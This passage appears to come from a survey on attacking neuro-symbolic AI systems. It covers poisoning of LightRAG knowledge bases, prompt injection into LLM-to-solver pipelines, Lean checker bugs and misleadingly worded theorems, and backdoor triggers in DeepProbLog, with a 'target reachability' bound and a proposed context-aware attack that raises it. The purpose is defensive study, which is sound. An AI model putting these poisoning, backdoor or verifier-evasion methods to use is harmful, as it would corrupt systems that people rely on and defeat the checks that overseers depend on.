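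*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (HE, 2026) compares attacks on the text and the graph in LightRAG, a system that searches both. The system answered 150 questions about UK building standards, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. An attack counted as successful only if the answer gave the attacker's value and left out the correct one. With five added passages per question, text in the style of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 33 questions, and passages aimed at shared relations in the graph succeeded on 22. HE had preregistered the prediction that the graph attack would succeed more often.

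This suggests a graph is not always the weaker target, but HE's graph attack left out the claim of being more recent, which had helped GRAGPoison most. In a separate test with three fabricated notices of amendments to the standards, the system repeated the false notice in all 18 answers.

Small edits to existing documents can also do a lot of damage. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) describes two such attacks. One changed only a few words and produced the attacker's chosen answers over 93 per cent of the time. The other broke up the graph as a whole, reducing accuracy from 95 to 50 per cent by changing less than 0.05 per cent of the text.

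### Attacks on rules

A false rule can have wider effects than a false fact because it can affect every case it applies to. The car in the earlier example stops for a red light or an obstacle. If an attacker changes the "or" in this rule to "and", the car stops only when both are present. At a green light, it drives into an obstacle even though its network has correctly recognised the light and the obstacle.

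Few experiments seem to have tested tampering with stored rules. *Logicbreaks* (2024) describes related attacks, in which text added to the input makes a language-model-style network lose a fact or fail to apply a rule. The network had learned to imitate rule-based inference, and the attacks worked by shifting its attention. A logic engine that runs stored rules has no attention mechanism, so these results do not carry over to it.

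Attackers can also manipulate learned rules less directly, by adding false facts. Suppose a system keeps a rule if it holds in at least 80 per cent of known cases. The rule "a drug that acts on a gene linked to a disease treats that disease" holds in 60 of 100 cases, so the system rejects it. If an attacker adds false facts about successful treatments for 20 of the other 40 cases, the rule holds in 80 and the system accepts it. The system then infers a treatment in the remaining 20 cases and in every new case that fits the rule.

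A test of attacks on rules would first need to state who can edit the rules, or the facts the system learns them from, and how many changes they can make. The tester should supply correct concepts, so that the network's mistakes do not affect the results, and compare chosen edits with the same number of random ones. Useful measures include the number of wrong conclusions, the effect on other cases, and whether the system's usual checks or a reviewer detects the change. Some errors would exist before any attack, since a person or a language model can write a rule incorrectly.

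### Auditing, signing and tracing facts

Defenders of explicit knowledge reply that people can inspect it. A reviewer can read "Mirai launches PDoS attacks", ask where it came from and delete it, but nobody can read a single network weight this way. Digital signatures are less distinctive, because an organisation can sign a file of weights as easily as a file of facts. A signature lets people detect changes made after signing, but it doesn't show that the original content was right.

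Inspection is also difficult because real graphs are so large. A reviewer who checks 1,000 random facts in the security graph after ROAR has added 100 false ones has about a 10 per cent chance of finding any of them. Records of where facts came from make the search much easier. A reviewer can start with recent additions from unfamiliar sources and, after finding one false fact, check everything else from the same contributor.

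Tracing an error works best with exact reasoning, because the program can list the facts behind each answer. The systems that ROAR attacked do not list these facts, because they choose answers by distance in a learned space, and each choice depends on many facts at once.

Two experiments used information about sources as a defence. Liang and colleagues added a trust score to each passage, 3 out of 5 for questionable sources and 5 out of 5 for clean ones. This reduced GRAGPoison's success rate from 89 to 46 per cent on one dataset. The language model still relied on many of the passages with low scores, and a real defender would not always know which sources should get a low score.

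HE used a stricter filter, which withheld passages from any document unless it was on an official list and its hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, matched the one listed. The filter stopped the attacks without a measurable loss of accuracy on normal questions. It checked only whether a document was registered and unaltered, not whether a passage was true, so it would also withhold a genuine amendment that nobody had registered. The result also depended on the settings, and a version that searched the graph differently lost 32 points of accuracy.

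Another of HE's defences checked each sentence of an answer against the evidence it cited. Every combination of defences that included this check met the target for stopping attacks, but did so by refusing to answer 69 to 80 per cent of the attacked questions. On normal questions, accuracy fell by up to 74 points. The attack success rate alone would not show this, because a refusal counts as a failed attack.

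HE also found a gap in the filter. LightRAG combines information from different documents into descriptions of entities and relations without recording the sources, so the filter cannot trace a description back to its documents. When HE left a genuine amendment off the official list, the filter withheld its passages, but the amendment's wording still reached the language model through the descriptions in 14 of 16 measurable cases. False text can reach the model the same way. HE therefore recommends checking documents before they enter the index.

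## Attacks on language models that use solvers and proof checkers

An organisation can check stored facts before a system uses them. But when a language model translates a problem into logic for a solver, it writes the facts and rules afresh for each question, so nobody can audit or sign them beforehand. The solver follows the formulas exactly, without receiving the original text.

*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a 2026 survey of this kind of translation, suggests that reliable tools could open formal verification to people without training in logic. Those people would also be the least able to notice a wrong formula.

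### From a policy to a verdict

Suppose a shop has this policy: "We refund an item if the customer bought it within the last 30 days and has not used it." A language model translates the policy into a formula:

R ↔ (d ≤ 30) ∧ ¬U

R means the customer gets a refund, d is the number of days since the purchase, and U means the customer has used the item. ↔ means "exactly when", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The formula goes to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. The formulas can combine logic with arithmetic.

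A customer bought a coat 12 days ago and has worn it, so the model adds d = 12 and U. To find out whether the shop must refuse a refund, the system also adds R and uses the solver to check whether all the statements can be true together. They cannot, because R requires ¬U and the facts include U. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that the customer gets no refund.

Now suppose the model drops the word "not" and writes R ↔ (d ≤ 30) ∧ U. The system adds ¬R to the same facts. Since 12 is less than 30 and the customer has used the coat, the rule requires R, so the solver again returns "unsatisfiable". This time it has validly proved that the customer does get a refund, but from a rule that misstates the shop's policy.

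The mistake reverses the verdict for every purchase made in the last 30 days. Older purchases still get the correct refusal, so a tester who tried only those would miss the mistake. A better test uses pairs of cases that differ in one condition, such as a worn coat and an unworn one bought on the same day.

Marra and colleagues point out that a guarantee covers what the user wants only if the formal specification captures it. This also applies to shields, programs that check an agent's actions against a specification and block or repair any that violate it. A shield built on the mistaken formula would block refunds for unworn coats.

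A customer could attack the system without changing the policy, by writing that the coat "counts as unused". The model might then add ¬U to the facts. If the shop's staff write and review the policy formula once, the model only has to translate the facts of each case, which leaves less to attack. The shop could also take facts such as the purchase date from its own records.

After the solver finishes, the model often has to report the result. The 2026 paper *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* is about this step. If the solver correctly rejects a refund but the model obeys an instruction in the customer's message to announce one, the reply will contradict the verdict. Software that reads the verdict directly from the solver before paying would avoid this particular failure.

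### Misleading and irrelevant text

Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested how robust the translation step is to altered text. They compared three ways for a model to answer true-or-false questions about a short passage: answering directly, reasoning step by step in ordinary language, or translating the passage and the question into first-order logic for a theorem prover. First-order logic can express statements about all or some members of a group, such as "all men are mortal".

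The experiments used GPT-4o-mini and six open models from the Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3.1 families. The 520 questions came from LogicBench, a benchmark that covers nine patterns of inference. One type of change added up to four irrelevant sentences before the passage. These were encyclopaedic facts, such as the distance between two places, logical statements such as "All dresses are clothes", or tautologies such as "True is not false". The other type negated part of the passage so that the correct answer changed, often to one that contradicts common sense.

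The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models when they translated the passage and got no chance to correct errors.

| Model | Original | Encyclopaedic facts | Logical statements | Tautologies | Negated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 72 | 62 | 53 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84 | 82 | 73 | 79 | 64 |

Irrelevant text did more harm to translation than to ordinary reasoning. With logical statements added, the seven models scored an average of 61 per cent for translation and 73 per cent for each of the other two methods. Hoppe and colleagues think the models tried to translate the added statements because these looked like part of the problem, but mostly left out the encyclopaedic facts. Tautologies caused trouble because the models used symbols for "true" and "false" that the required notation did not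 include.

Many of these failures were formulas that the prover could not read. The three weakest models produced a readable formula for 4 to 37 per cent of the altered questions. Hoppe and colleagues replaced each unreadable formula with a random guess, which lowered the scores. A real system could refuse to answer instead, and an attacker who added irrelevant text would then mostly make it unavailable. When the formulas were readable, translation was more accurate than ordinary reasoning for most kinds of irrelevant text.

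Negated passages are more worrying. They did not lead to more unreadable formulas, so the lower scores must come from formulas that ran but had the wrong meaning, as in the refund example. Average accuracy fell by 12 to 13 points both with formulas and with ordinary reasoning. Part of that fall may be due to differences between the question sets. In the original set, 340 of the 520 answers were false, so a program that always answered "false" would have scored 65 per cent. The same program would have scored 50 per cent on the negated set, which had only 160 questions, split equally between true and false answers.

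Telling a model about its errors reduced the number of unreadable formulas but did not consistently raise accuracy, probably because many of the corrected formulas still had the wrong meaning. The researchers also tried automatic warnings about suspicious formulas, for example when the question used a term that was missing from the translated passage. GPT-4o-mini triggered 161 warnings on the unaltered questions, and one round of correction resolved 54 of them. The choice of notation also mattered. Negation lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 20 points in standard logical notation but by 12 in TPTP, a notation designed for theorem provers.

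These models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. But the researchers chose the irrelevant sentences at random, while an attacker could try many and keep the most harmful.

Translation remained difficult for some newer models, even when the source text was not written to mislead. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), the best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.7, passed 20.3 per cent of the formalisation tests based on a logic textbook, and the weakest passed 2.1 per cent. Even with three attempts, every model passed fewer than 26 per cent.

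Much larger projects succeeded in the same year. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that Anthropic's system produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of code. An AI system looking for a proof can keep trying until the checker accepts one. But the checker will also accept a definition with the wrong meaning, so acceptance doesn't tell the system whether it has written the right definition.

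### Checking the translation

*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) describes two measures that researchers commonly report separately: the share of translations that run, and the share of those that lead to the correct answer. Assessing an attack requires both. Suppose an attack corrupts 40 of a shop's 100 translations and leaves the other 60 correct. If the 40 fail to run, the shop's staff must handle those cases. If they run but have the wrong meaning, the shop makes 40 wrong decisions without any warning.

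According to *CPUNeSy* (2026), earlier systems added many ways to repair a translation but still accepted the finished formal problem without checking whether the source text supported each premise. *CPUNeSy* adds this check before the solver runs. In the refund example, the check should reject the formula without "not". It would be less useful against the customer who writes that a worn coat counts as unused, since the source text contains that claim.

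*SymDiag* (2026) uses two separate translations to help distinguish translation errors from reasoning errors. One of them first restates the sentence in stricter language. If each translation were wrong 10 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 1 per cent of cases. But a misleading sentence could cause the same error in both, so the translations could agree and still be wrong.

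### Wrong answers from the solver

Even when the translation is correct, the solver can return a wrong answer. SMT solvers are complex programs, and a bug can make one return "satisfiable" for formulas that contradict each other, or "unsatisfiable" for formulas that do not. The first error is easier to catch because the solver can usually supply values for the variables, which another program can check. An "unsatisfiable" answer comes with no values to check, and it is the answer that counts as a proof in the refund system.

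Developers look for such errors by fuzzing, the automatic generation of test inputs. A fuzzer can produce thousands of formulas and give each one to two solvers. If one solver returns "satisfiable" and the other "unsatisfiable", one of them is wrong. This comparison misses errors that both solvers share.

A fuzzer can also build formulas whose correct answer is known in advance. For example, x > 3 and y < 2 can both be true, with x = 4 and y = 1. The fuzzer introduces a new variable z = x + y and replaces x with z − y, which gives

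(z − y > 3) ∧ (y < 2)

The values y = 1 and z = 5 satisfy this formula, so a solver that returns "unsatisfiable" has a bug. A fuzzer that repeats such steps with larger formulas can reach combinations of operations that developers would not think to test. When it finds a failure, it removes parts of the formula one at a time to find the smallest version that still fails, which makes the error easier to locate.

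An attacker may not be able to exploit a solver bug found by fuzzing when a language model writes the solver's input. The attacker in the refund example controls only the customer's message, and would have to get the model to write a formula that triggers the bug. The risk is greater if users can submit their own formulas or code. A red team can measure this risk by collecting the formulas that the model writes under attack and running them through a second solver. Some solvers can also output a proof when they answer "unsatisfiable", which a separate program can check.

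### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean separates finding a proof from checking it. A person, a language model or an automatic tool can find the proof by any method, and a small program called the kernel then checks every step. An error in the search can waste time, but it cannot cause Lean to accept a false theorem unless the kernel also has a bug.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to trick the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. The chapter recommends increasingly strict checks.

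| Check | What it catches | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | Unfinished steps in the theorem and honest bugs in proof-writing tools | The imported libraries |
| List of axioms | Unfinished steps and added axioms anywhere the theorem depends on them | The honesty of the libraries' authors |
| Replaying the stored proofs | Theorems that code has added without a check | The stored files and the computer |
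| Comparator | Attempts to change the theorem's meaning or tamper with the computer | The original wording, the isolated environment and the kernel |

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's logic has three standard axioms, and users can add their own. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* warns that false or contradictory axioms undermine the proofs that rely on them. In the refund example, suppose someone adds the axiom "no customer has used a returned item". This contradicts the fact that the customer has worn the coat, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. Lean could then prove that the customer should get a refund, that they should not, or that 1 equals 2.

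Lean also has a placeholder for unfinished steps, called `sorry`, that can stand in for a proof of anything. The editor can still show check marks for a theorem if the gap is in an earlier result that the theorem uses. The theorem's list of axioms reveals the gap, because Lean records the placeholder as an axiom.

An unexpected entry can appear in the list without tampering. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a check of 26 Lean files that supported claims on a personal website. Eight theorems relied on a standard axiom that the site had not listed. In one example, the extra axiom appeared after a Lean update, although the theorem had not changed.

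The documentation recommends Comparator for proofs from untrusted sources. The user writes the theorem in a trusted file, and Comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment. It then replays the proof through the kernel and checks that the proof establishes the statement in the trusted file. This prevents a submitter from substituting an easier theorem, but it cannot correct a mistake in how the user worded the theorem.

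### Bugs in the checker

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that passed Lean's kernel. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel did not check part of an unusual kind of definition. The logic behind Lean was sound, but its implementation had a mistake.

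The false proof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. Nanoda had a different bug. Its developers had fixed it a week earlier, but the published proof had been checked with an older version. Lean's developers released a fix for the kernel one hour after receiving a reduced version of the problem.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was sceptical of independent checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an invalid proof that the main kernel had accepted, and compared them to a spare car that breaks down along with the first. De Moura replies that an attacker now needs two different bugs, and that users should keep both checkers up to date. Soon after the Collatz case, an AI system specialised in cybersecurity found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, which the developers fixed in six sets of changes. Nanoda caught all of these.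 This is good evidence that a second checker adds protection, although the Collatz case shows that the protection is incomplete.

A bug outside the kernel can also mislead users. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) described an error in how Lean extracts part of a text string. The error could make the editor show check marks beside a meaningless proof, and it affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1.

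Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four that now come with Lean. One, con-leche, has a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided the set theory used in the proof is consistent. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still contain bugs, so the developers also produced a version in the programming language Rust and proved that it follows the same checking method. An error would go unnoticed only if it affected both versions.

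Breitner (2026), who supervised the work on con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. These bugs are a reason for red teams to use several checkers, but so far they have been a much smaller practical problem than badly worded theorems.

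### What the theorem actually says

Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example of bad wording. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. A natural-looking Lean version uses Lean's type for natural numbers, which includes 0, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it can't be proved.

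Anyone who attempted a proof would discover that mistake. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. If the statement required n to be at least 3 and at most 2, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a very short proof. Similarly, for a safety policy, a theorem that an agent never makes a forbidden payment is true but useless if the definition of "forbidden" accidentally excludes every payment.

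The meaning of a formal statement often depends on definitions elsewhere. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to a Xena Project post, around 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and the author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate ones. The author considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. This is reasonable because many wrong definitions would have made the theorem false and therefore unprovable, but a proof gives little protection against wrong definitions that make the theorem easier to prove.

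Sometimes the formal theorem is a different result from the one in the paper. OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code by the Xena Project's count. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, a paper on Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, came with a formal proof of one of its corollaries. OpenAI had not promised a formal proof of the main result, but a reader who knew only that the paper had Lean code could easily have assumed there was one. In a much smaller check by Artificial Wasteland, six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the website went beyond what the files proved.

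Even when the theorem is right, the formal proof may not follow the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, asked a chatbot to translate a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0. The chatbot found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof, although the user's written proof was still wrong.

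Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the paper limits the size of a function using four additional derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. They argue that the Lean code does not verify every argument in the paper, though they accept that it establishes the main theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

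This matters when a language model checks a safety argument. An engineer might submit a faulty argument that a robot always stops in time, and the model might find a different, valid proof. The robot would stop in time under the stated assumptions, but if the engineer reused the faulty reasoning for a heavier robot, the earlier proof would not show that the heavier robot stops in time. A reviewer who wants to approve the reasoning as well as the conclusion has to compare the two arguments step by step.

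## Whether the rules permit the attacker's goal

An attacker who cannot change the facts, the rules or the translation is limited to outputs the program can already produce, and these may not include the one the attacker wants. This limit had a large effect in the September 2026 backdoor experiments of Corallo and colleagues, where the same trigger, used against systems of the same design, succeeded almost every time for one goal and never for another.

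### Four tasks and four triggers

Corallo and colleagues trained a DeepProbLog system and an ordinary neural network on each of four tasks. When a task had a clean context c, both systems received it, and the ordinary network could use it directly to compute its answer.

One task was the digit addition, with a known number from 0 to 9, and another used multiplication. In the third, the system identified a piece of clothing in a picture, given the name of a second item. The program accepted only items that suited the same season as the second item and were worn on a different part of the body. The driving task had no separate context, and its 21 concepts determined four yes-or-no actions: drive forward, stop, turn left and turn right.

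The attacker altered 10 per cent of the training images with one of four triggers. BadNet adds a small patch, WaNet warps the image slightly, ReFool blends in a reflection, and FTrojan makes faint changes across the whole image. In the targeted attacks, the attacker gave every altered image the same false answer, whatever c was. In the untargeted attacks, the attacker replaced each answer with the next one in a fixed order.

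With the BadNet patch, an attacker could make DeepProbLog output the product 0 in 99.9 per cent of cases, as often as the ordinary network. The attacker could never make it output 13, because no two digits multiply to 13. The ordinary network has no such restriction and output 13 in 60 per cent of cases on average. The standard deviation was 49 percentage points, which suggests that the backdoor worked almost perfectly in three of the five runs and failed in the other two.

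In the driving task, the patch made the ordinary network output "forward" and "stop" together 99.7 per cent of the time. DeepProbLog never did so, because its rules exclude that combination. The clean training data also had no examples of a car taking no action, but the rules allow it, and DeepProbLog gave that output for 99.3 per cent of the triggered images. The protection therefore did not come from the combination being absent from the training data. Attacks targeting "forward" alone and "stop" alone succeeded 97 and 98 per cent of the time.

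Blocking the contradictory command is useful, but an attacker who wants a crash can ask for "forward" instead. A short check on an ordinary network's outputs could also block the contradiction.

### When any wrong answer will do

The rules gave much less protection against untargeted attacks. In the addition task, any misread digit still gives a sum that the rules allow. BadNet succeeded on that task 92.6 per cent of the time against DeepProbLog and 98.4 per cent against the ordinary network. On the driving task, its rates were 95.7 and 94.6 per cent, respectively. WaNet did better against DeepProbLog on addition, succeeding 86.4 per cent of the time, compared with 55.6 per cent against the ordinary network.

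Multiplication was the exception, with WaNet succeeding 0.6 per cent of the time against DeepProbLog and 83.3 per cent against the ordinary network. ReFool succeeded 12.7 per cent of the time against DeepProbLog and 91.2 per cent against the ordinary network. Corallo and colleagues attribute the lower rates against DeepProbLog to the large number of possible products, which makes it harder for the attack to find a pattern that fits the rules.

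The attacker's choice of false answers may be a simpler explanation for the low success rates on multiplication. The attacker raised each product by one. If c is 2 or more, the result is never a multiple of c, so about nine in ten of the false answers were impossible under the rules, and DeepProbLog could learn little from them. If the attacker had added c instead, a picture of a 5 with c = 8 would have been given the answer 48 rather than 40, which the rules permit if the digit is read as a 6. Adding c produces a possible answer for every digit except 9. Corallo and colleagues did not try this, so their results are weak evidence that the rules of multiplication protect against untargeted attacks.

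### Target reachability

To predict which targeted attacks will work, Corallo and colleagues define target reachability, the largest share of inputs that one fixed false concept could send to the attacker's chosen output t:

R(t) = max_z Σ_c π(c) · 1[the program derives t from z and c]

Here π(c) is the share of inputs with context c. For a given false concept z, the sum is the total share of the contexts in which z leads to t. The maximum is the sum for the concept that works best for the attacker. If a trigger always produces the same concept, the attack cannot succeed more often than R(t).

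For multiplication, suppose all ten values of c are equally common. If a trigger makes the network read a 0, the product is 0 for every c, so R(0) = 1. No digit gives 13 with any c, so R(13) = 0. The product 24 comes from 3 × 8, 4 × 6, 6 × 4 or 8 × 3. A false 3 therefore gives 24 only when c is 8, and a false 4, 6 or 8 also works with only one value of c, so R(24) = 0.1.

The table compares reachability, as a percentage, with the success rates of the BadNet attacks. It uses the contexts that occurred in the tests, so some values differ slightly from what they would be if all contexts were equally common.

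| Task | Attacker's target | Reachability | DeepProbLog | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 99.9 |
| Addition | 9 | 10.5 | 9.8 | 99.8 |
| Addition | 13 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 99.9 |
| Multiplication | 0 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Multiplication | 1 | 10.3 | 8.2 | 80.1 |
| Multiplication | 13 | 0 | 0 | 59.9 |
| Multiplication | 24 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 80.7 |
| Multiplication | 81 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 80.1 |
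| Clothing | Bag | 81.2 | 81.6 | 99.9 |
| Clothing | Trousers | 81.0 | 81.5 | 99.9 |
| Clothing | T-shirt | 60.5 | 58.8 | 99.4 |
| Clothing | Ankle boot | 56.6 | 56.7 | 99.9 |
| Driving | Forward | 100 | 97.3 | 97.9 |
| Driving | Stop | 100 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Driving | No action | 100 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| Driving | Forward and stop | 0 | 0 | 99.7 |

The predictions for DeepProbLog are all close. A few success rates exceed the limit by a fraction of a point, probably because the two figures come from slightly different sets of inputs. The published comparison looks less exact because it averages all four triggers, including FTrojan, which failed on arithmetic. That average is 76.6 per cent for the product 0.

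An attack's success can depend as much on how common each context is as on the rules. A T-shirt is compatible with four of the ten possible second items, but those four made up about 60 per cent of the contexts in the test, and the attack succeeded in 58.8 per cent of cases. An attacker who assumed that all ten items were equally common would have expected to succeed at most 40 per cent of the time.

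Reachability is less informative for driving. All the concepts come from the attacker's image, so R(t) is 1 if any combination of concepts leads to the target and 0 if none does. It doesn't indicate how hard a permitted target is to reach. WaNet reached the three permitted driving outputs only 47 to 59 per cent of the time against DeepProbLog, and about as often against the ordinary network.

### A problem in the counting

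Corallo and colleagues' definition of success excludes inputs whose correct answer is already the target, so an attack that does nothing should score 0. On DeepProbLog, however, the failed FTrojan attack scored 19.0 per cent for the product 0, 3.8 per cent for the product 24 and 10.1 per cent for the sum 9. These scores are close to the rates at which those answers occur without any attack: 19, 4 and 10 of the 100 possible pairs of a digit and a known number.

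A breakdown by context points to the same mistake. For the target product 0, it includes 1,033 inputs with c = 0, whose answer was already 0 before the attack. The published rates therefore seem to count inputs that the definition excludes.

The main contrasts still hold, because the attack for the product 0 also succeeded almost every time with every other value of c, and the impossible targets still scored 0. The result for the sum 9 is much less informative, because a working attack that always produced the same false digit and an attack with no effect would both score about 10 per cent.

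### The network still learns the trigger

DeepProbLog's network seems to have detected the trigger, despite the low success rates. When Corallo and colleagues plotted how the encoder represents each image, the images with the trigger formed their own cluster, even when the attacker had altered only 1 per cent of the training data. This cluster appeared earlier in DeepProbLog than in the ordinary network and became tighter as the share of altered images rose.

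A separate cluster shows only that the network can distinguish images with the trigger. The breakdown by context is better evidence that the network had learned to connect the trigger with a false concept, because the trigger worked almost every time the rules allowed it to. When the attacker wanted the sum 0, DeepProbLog gave that sum in 96.6 per cent of cases with c = 0 and in none with any other value of c. When the target was a bag, the attack succeeded at least 99.9 per cent of the time with nine of the ten second items and never when the second item was also a bag.

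The backdoor could therefore become more dangerous if someone used the same network with another program. A network that has learned to read a marked digit as 0 can produce the sum 0 only when c is 0, but it would produce the product 0 for all ten values of c if connected to the multiplication program. A team that reuses a vision network should test the network's concepts directly, because low attack success rates under the old rules are weak evidence of how often attacks will succeed under the new ones.

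### An attacker who can see the context

Corallo and colleagues describe reachability as a limit on every attack, but they derive it by assuming that a trigger always produces the same concept. Their untargeted attack on addition does not meet this assumption, because the false digit depended on the image. The same trigger made the network read a 5 as a 6 and a 2 as a 3.

Varying the digit in this way isn't enough to get around the limit. DeepProbLog's network never receives c, so if the false digits are unrelated to c, a mixture of them does no better on average than the best single digit. For the product 24, for example, the attack succeeded in 13.7 per cent of cases when c was 3, 33.1 per cent when it was 4, 36.7 per cent when it was 6 and 14.4 per cent when it was 8. These rates add up to 98 per cent, as expected if the network read nearly every marked image as an 8, 6, 4 or 3. Each reading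 gives 24 with only one of the ten values of c, so the overall rate is about 10 per cent.

An attacker who can see c could choose the false digit to suit it. Suppose the attacker plants a different mark for each digit during training. To get the product 24, the attacker uses the mark for 3 when c is 8 and the mark for 4 when c is 6. The attack can now work for four of the ten values of c (3, 4, 6 and 8), which raises the limit from 0.1 to 0.4. To get the sum 9, the attacker uses the mark for 9 − c, which exists for every c, so the limit rises from 0.1 to 1.

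In the formula, the maximum moves inside the sum, because the attacker now chooses the best concept separately for each context:

R*(t) = Σ_c π(c) · max_z 1[the program derives t from z and c]

| Target | Limit with one fixed digit | Limit with a digit chosen to suit c |
|---|---|---|
| Sum 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum 9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Sum 13 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Product 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Product 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Product 24 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
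| Product 81 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The clothing task would not change, because the program can output "bag" only if the network predicts a bag.

These higher limits are calculations, and Corallo and colleagues did not test such an attack. Research on other systems suggests that it is feasible. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) describes a backdoor that lets an attacker make an ordinary classifier assign an image to any class they pick. *SFIBA* (2025) describes attacks that give each target class its own trigger, though it notes that existing methods have difficulty covering every class while keeping the triggers hard to see.

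The attacker would also have to plant each false digit through the final answers alone. Langeveld (2025), in *The Effect of Adverserial Attacks on Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, did this for one digit in a DeepProbLog system that adds two handwritten digits. Langeveld put a patch on one of the two images and changed the training answer to the sum that would be correct if that digit were a 0. After tuning, the attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 92 per cent. The study had only a few training runs for each setting. Planting ten marks would be harder because they would have to share the altered images.

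The second set of limits also separates two sources of protection: checking the answer against the rule and keeping c away from the network. The ordinary network receives c and can learn to answer 24 whatever the value of c. If a final check rejected every answer that is not c times a digit, 24 would still pass for four values of c, which again gives 0.4. DeepProbLog's further reduction to 0.1 comes from keeping c away from the network, and this reduction disappears if the attacker can see c and choose the mark to match. A defender should therefore use R*(t) when an outsider could know the context, such as a public map or a price list.

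### Semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks

Four bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology, all from June 2025, tested backdoors in systems that use rules as a training penalty. A network trained this way can still break the rules in use, so the rules do not limit which outputs an attacker can reach. The theses are weaker evidence than the later study by Corallo and colleagues because their experiments were small and had little or no repetition. They are also not fully independent of that study, since Andrea Agiollo supervised the theses and co-wrote the study.

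Becerra Merodio (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, used semantic loss on photographs of faces. The attacker wanted a small patch to make the network predict a moustache. The attack succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time without rules, 68.1 per cent with 50 rules, and 99.5 per cent when the rules did not mention moustaches. The rules that helped linked the moustache label to other labels, for example by forbidding it alongside "no beard". The attacker had added the moustache label without changing the others, so many of the altered examples broke these rules. An attacker who also removed "no beard" would avoid that conflict.

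Giving the rules ten times as much weight reduced the attack's success rate to 9.4 per cent. But balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on present and absent labels, fell from about 77 to 63 per cent. Guessing scores 50 per cent, so the network lost about half of its advantage over guessing. Becerra Merodio used one random seed, and the attack's success rate was still fluctuating at the end of training. With other patch sizes and positions, the final success rate was as high as 78 per cent.

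The quality of the rules mattered too. Hamar (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Networks Against Backdoor Threats*, trained networks to recognise 45 attributes of 20 kinds of animal. The attacker used WaNet to make them predict an impossible animal with hooves, flippers and the ability to fly. About 500 rules extracted automatically from the data gave little protection. Rare attributes had produced false rules. For example, if only two animals eat insects, one big and one small, the data can seem to support contradictory rules about size. Hamar removed such rules and checked the rest by hand. The remaining 300 or so clearly reduced the attack's success, but the attacker overcame much of this protection by altering more of the training images.

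Attacks on Logic Tensor Networks worked well when the false answers fitted the rules. In *Towards Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Data Poisoning Backdoor Attacks*, Guranda (2025) put a white square on one of two digits and changed the labelled sum to what it would be if that digit were a 1. A six-by-six-pixel square in the centre made the network classify the digit as a 1 every time, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 95 per cent. The attack succeeded only 12 per cent of the time with a four-by-four-pixel square in the corner.

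When both digits had the square, the reported success rate was 0, but this figure is misleading. Guranda counted an attack as successful only if the network read both digits as 1, although the false sum, which was always 2, can also come from 0 + 2. In one of these tests, the system gave the attacker's sum in 45 per cent of cases. In a harder task with two-digit numbers, several attacks scored 100 per cent only because training had collapsed. Accuracy on clean images was 0.3 per cent, which any user would notice.

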